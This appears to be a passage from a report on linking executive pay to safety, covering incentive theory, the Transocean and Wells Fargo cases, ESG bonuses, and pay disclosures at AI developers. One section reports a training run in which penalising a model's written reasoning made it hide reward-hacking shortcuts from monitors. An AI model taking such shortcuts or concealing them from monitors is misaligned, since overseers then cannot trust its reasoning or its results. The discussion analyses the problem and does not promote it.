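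- **Pay.** The manager gets a salary plus *b*₁ for each measured hour of revenue work and *b*₂ for each measured hour of safety work.
- **Measurement.** The revenue figure is accurate, but the safety figure contains random error. A safety bonus therefore makes pay uncertain, and the company has to compensate the manager for that. The safety measure's reliability, *q*, runs from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). It equals 1/(1 + *rσ*²), where *σ*² is the variance of the error and *r* is how strongly the manager dislikes risk.

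The company does best with these bonus rates:

*b*₂ = *qV*₂

*b*₁ = *V*₁ − *k*(1 − *q*)*V*₂

The first equation means that a company should pay less for a result it measures badly. The second means that it should also pay less for revenue when it measures safety badly, even though it measures revenue perfectly. The reduction is larger when the tasks compete more strongly or safety is worth more. If the tasks don't compete, *k* is 0 and the revenue bonus should equal the full value of the work.

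Suppose an extra hour on revenue is worth $900, an extra hour on safety is worth $600, *k* is 0.5, and the formula gives the manager's cost in hundreds of dollars. The company's net gain is the value of the work minus the manager's costs of effort and uncertain pay.

| Pay scheme | Revenue bonus per hour | Safety bonus per hour | Change in revenue hours | Change in safety hours | Net gain per week |
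|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full revenue bonus, no safety bonus | $900 | $0 | +12 | −6 | $1,800 |
| Smaller revenue bonus, no safety bonus | $600 | $0 | +8 | −4 | $2,400 |
| Both bonuses, half-reliable safety measure | $750 | $300 | +8 | −1 | $3,300 |
| Both bonuses, perfect safety measure | $900 | $600 | +8 | +2 | $4,200 |

In the first row, 12 more hours on revenue are worth $10,800, but the 6 hours lost from safety cost $3,600 and the manager's extra effort costs $5,400, so the net gain is $1,800. Cutting the revenue bonus by a third raises the net gain to $2,400, because the manager neglects safety less. If an hour of safety work were worth $1,800 and nobody could measure it, the best revenue bonus would be 900 − 0.5 × 1,800 = 0, so the company should pay a fixed salary.

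Holmström and Milgrom used this result to explain why employers often pay fixed salaries even when they can measure part of a job well. They gave the example of teachers, who may neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking if their pay depends on test scores. The model also shows a limit to Jensen's argument for a single objective, because even a board that knows exactly how it wants to trade revenue against safety can pay managers only for what someone measures.

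### Transocean's best year for safety

Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on April 20, 2010. Eleven people died, nine of them Transocean employees. The following April, Transocean told its shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety performance, and it paid executives about two-thirds of their target safety bonus.

Safety made up 25% of the formula for annual cash bonuses. The company measured it by the injury rate and by a second rate that reflected each incident's potential severity. In a large workforce, even a disaster can barely change the injury rate. If about 18,000 employees each worked 2,000 hours a year, nine deaths would add only 0.05 to the number of injuries per 200,000 hours. BP had taken false reassurance from the same kind of rate before the Texas City explosion.

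The formula could produce this result from accurate data. Transocean's directors could have set the formula aside, since the company had withheld all executive bonuses for 2009 after four workers died. After public criticism, the executives gave their 2010 safety bonuses, more than $250,000 in total, to a memorial fund for the victims.

### Wells Fargo's sales targets

The US bank Wells Fargo judged its branches partly by how many products each household bought. It aimed for eight, while the average was about six. Many employees met their sales quotas by opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for.

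In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties. It had identified about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit card applications that customers might not have authorised, and a wider review later raised the total to as many as 3.5 million accounts. In 2020 it paid another $3 billion to settle federal investigations.

The targets also made the directors' information less reliable. Products per household had been a sign of how much customers trusted the bank, but fake accounts raised it too. Wells Fargo had dismissed about 5,300 employees over five years for improper sales practices. According to the independent directors' 2017 investigation, managers told a board committee in 2015 that the number was 230, and the board learned the full number only from the 2016 settlement.

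### Environmental and social goals in executive pay

Many companies already pay executives for results that are hard to measure. In *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (2022), Bebchuk and Tallarita studied 97 of the largest US companies and found that about 53% included environmental, social or governance goals in their chief executive's pay for 2020.

Bebchuk and Tallarita had two main objections. First, the goals usually covered only a few interests of a few groups, such as workforce diversity. By Holmström and Milgrom's reasoning, executives may then neglect everything else that matters to employees and the public. Second, companies disclosed so little that, in almost every case, outsiders couldn't tell whether the goals changed anything or just raised the chief executive's pay.

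Later evidence supports the second objection. In *ESG Overperformance?* (2024), the law professors Adam Badawi and Robert Bartlett found that 2% of companies that disclosed their results had missed all their environmental and social goals, while 22% had missed all their financial goals. Easy targets are a more likely explanation for this gap than executives being unusually good at meeting environmental and social goals.

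Caroline Flammer, Bryan Hong and Dylan Minor (2019) reported more favourable results. In their study of large US companies from 2004 to 2013, companies had lower emissions and more environmental patents after adding such goals to executive pay. Companies that adopt these goals may already be planning to improve, which makes the effect of pay hard to isolate. Emissions are also easier to measure than the risk of an AI disaster, so the study is better evidence for paying executives to reduce a well-measured harm than for paying them for safety in general.

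### What technology companies disclose

Microsoft has tied executive pay to security. In 2023 hackers linked to China read US officials' email through a Microsoft service, and a government review the next year called the company's security culture inadequate. Since July 2024, one-third of the individual-performance portion of senior leaders' bonuses has depended on cybersecurity. The board's compensation committee judges each leader's work, so outsiders have no formula to check.

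The amounts are small compared with the leaders' shares. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, asked for a lower cash bonus for the year to June 2024 because of the security failures. He received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million, but his total pay rose 63% to $79.1 million. Microsoft's rule also concerns protection against hackers, which is only one part of AI safety.

Anthropic told investors that most of its executives' intended pay consists of share awards and options that vest over time. These are meant to keep executives at the company and align their incentives with long-term shareholder value, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options*. Some awards also have a performance condition, but executives met it when the registration statement for the share sale took effect. Neither NDTV Profit nor Financial Express mentions a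 safety measure in its account of executives' pay.

Directors' pay follows a similar pattern. Financial Express reports that outside directors will receive $100,000 a year in cash and, from 2027, $325,000 a year in shares. About three-quarters of this basic pay will then depend on the share price, even for directors chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Vas Narasimhan, one of the directors the trust chose, chairs the committee that oversees executive pay. The trust's chair gets a fixed fee.

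The value of their shares would influence Anthropic's founders far more than any ordinary bonus. Each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* If delaying a release lowered the share price by 1%, each founder would lose at least $200 million on paper, so a $1 million bonus for the delay would make almost no difference. Dario Amodei's pledge to give away 80% would cut his personal loss to about $40 million, but Anthropic describes the pledge as "voluntary, revocable", according to *Dario Amodei’s 80% pledge is ‘voluntary, revocable’, Anthropic says* (Dina, 2026).

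Other developers disclose little that links pay to AI safety. In 2022 Alphabet introduced bonuses of up to $2 million for senior Google executives who contributed to social and environmental goals, a much broader category than AI safety. OpenAI isn't listed, so US stock market rules don't require it to report executive pay each year.

Christopher Marquis, a management professor at Cambridge, wants the law to go further. In *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* (2025), he proposes that public benefit corporations write measurable goals with deadlines into their governing documents and tie bonuses and promotion to them. One of his suggested goals is the safety of a developer's models. The independent audits he includes would help against manipulation, but the plan would still draw effort away from whatever the goals left out.

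### A penalty that hid the problem

AI developers face a version of Goodhart's law when they train models, with an automated score in place of a bonus. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors check this text for signs of trouble, such as a plan to take a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

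If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, became 126 by the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Anyone who counted only the words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. The run was small and wasn't part of any released model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. An executive with a bonus at stake may also respond differently from a model. But if a board punishes managers for every problem they report, it should expect some problems to disappear from the reports without being fixed.

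### Ways to make safety pay harder to game

A board can require executives to meet certain conditions before they receive any bonus, so that revenue growth can't compensate for a failure. Under Transocean's formula, by contrast, a complete failure on safety could cost executives only a quarter of their target bonus, and strong financial results could make up for that loss.

Executives may hide incidents if reporting them reduces their pay. If a bonus requires that no model break into an outside system, an executive who learns of a break-in in December can lose the year's bonus by reporting it. Directors can instead set conditions on conduct, such as completing outside tests before every release and reporting every serious incident to the board within 15 days. An executive who reports a break-in then keeps the bonus, and risks losing all of it only by hiding the break-in. However, these conditions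 give executives no reason to do more than what they require.

Deferred pay helps with problems that take time to appear. Anthropic found its January 2026 break-in only in September, months after executives could have received a bonus for safety in the first quarter. A board can hold back the money for several years and cancel it if an incident comes to light, or write a contract that lets the company reclaim money it has already paid. Wells Fargo cancelled or reclaimed about $69 million in pay from its former chief executive, John Stumpf, and about $67 million from Carrie Tolstedt, who had run its branches. It acted after the scandal was public, so it was punishing past conduct, but executives elsewhere now know that boards sometimes take back pay.

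Nasdaq's rules require listed companies to reclaim executives' incentive pay that was based on financial results the company later corrects. The rules don't cover safety failures or shares that vest only with time, so a board that wants to reclaim pay after a safety failure has to write its own policy. The board should also defer cash rather than shares, because more shares would give executives another reason to worry about the stock price during a delay.

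Directors can keep some indicators out of pay altogether. Incident logs and staff surveys are good candidates because managers can easily suppress them. Google takes a similar approach in training, and thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes its statement that "we avoid training directly against our monitors", which is meant to keep the monitors useful for finding misbehaviour. In aviation, US pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a NASA programme can usually avoid a penalty, so the authorities learn about errors they would otherwise miss. Even when pay isn't at stake, managers still have a reason to hide bad figures, because they know that directors who see them may replace the managers responsible.

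An audit that changes unpredictably makes it harder for managers to work only on what will be checked. Suppose a company has eight safeguards and an outside team picks two at random each quarter. Managers who neglect one safeguard have a 25% chance of being discovered in any quarter and 68% over a year. If they neglect four, the chance in a single quarter is 79%. They have to maintain all eight to be prepared for the audit. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) found that uncertainty about what an employer will reward can make people divide their effort more evenly, although it also makes their pay riskier. The outside team can repeat a few tests every time to follow trends and change the rest.

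Holmström and Milgrom also suggested giving the tasks to different people. A sales director can then earn a large revenue bonus while the head of safety has a fixed salary and the authority to delay a release. This stops one person from neglecting safety to earn more, but the chief executive still has to choose between their recommendations.

### Is a flawed safety bonus better than none?

Executives who own shares already earn more when revenue grows, so leaving safety out of their pay gives them a reason to favor revenue over safety. A board that waits for a perfect safety measure has in effect chosen the first or second row of the earlier table. The third row is better than both, even though its safety measure is only half reliable. The company gains $3,300 a week instead of $2,400, and the manager neglects one hour of safety work instead of four.

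This result depends on errors in the safety figure being random and outside the manager's control, as they are in the model. If managers can raise the figure by reclassifying incidents, the company pays $300 for each claimed hour of safety work and may get nothing in return. The bonus could even make matters worse, because directors who trust the figure would stop looking for other evidence.

Bonuses can also weaken people's sense of duty. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied Israeli day-care centres that began fining parents for collecting their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, apparently because parents now saw the extra time as a service they could buy, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Engineers who already care about safety might come to treat it as one more quota if they are paid a bonus for it. A day-care fine is very different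 from an executive's bonus, but the finding is a reason to keep the safety bonus modest and to start with senior managers, whose pay already depends on commercial results.

Linking pay to a safety measure therefore makes the most sense when improving safety is easier than improving the figure by other means. If an outside team designs new kinds of sabotage attempts for Cedar every year and keeps them secret until the test, the board could reasonably link part of a deferred cash bonus to the share of attempts that the monitors catch. If Cedar's own staff design the attempts and mark the results, directors should not link pay to that figure.
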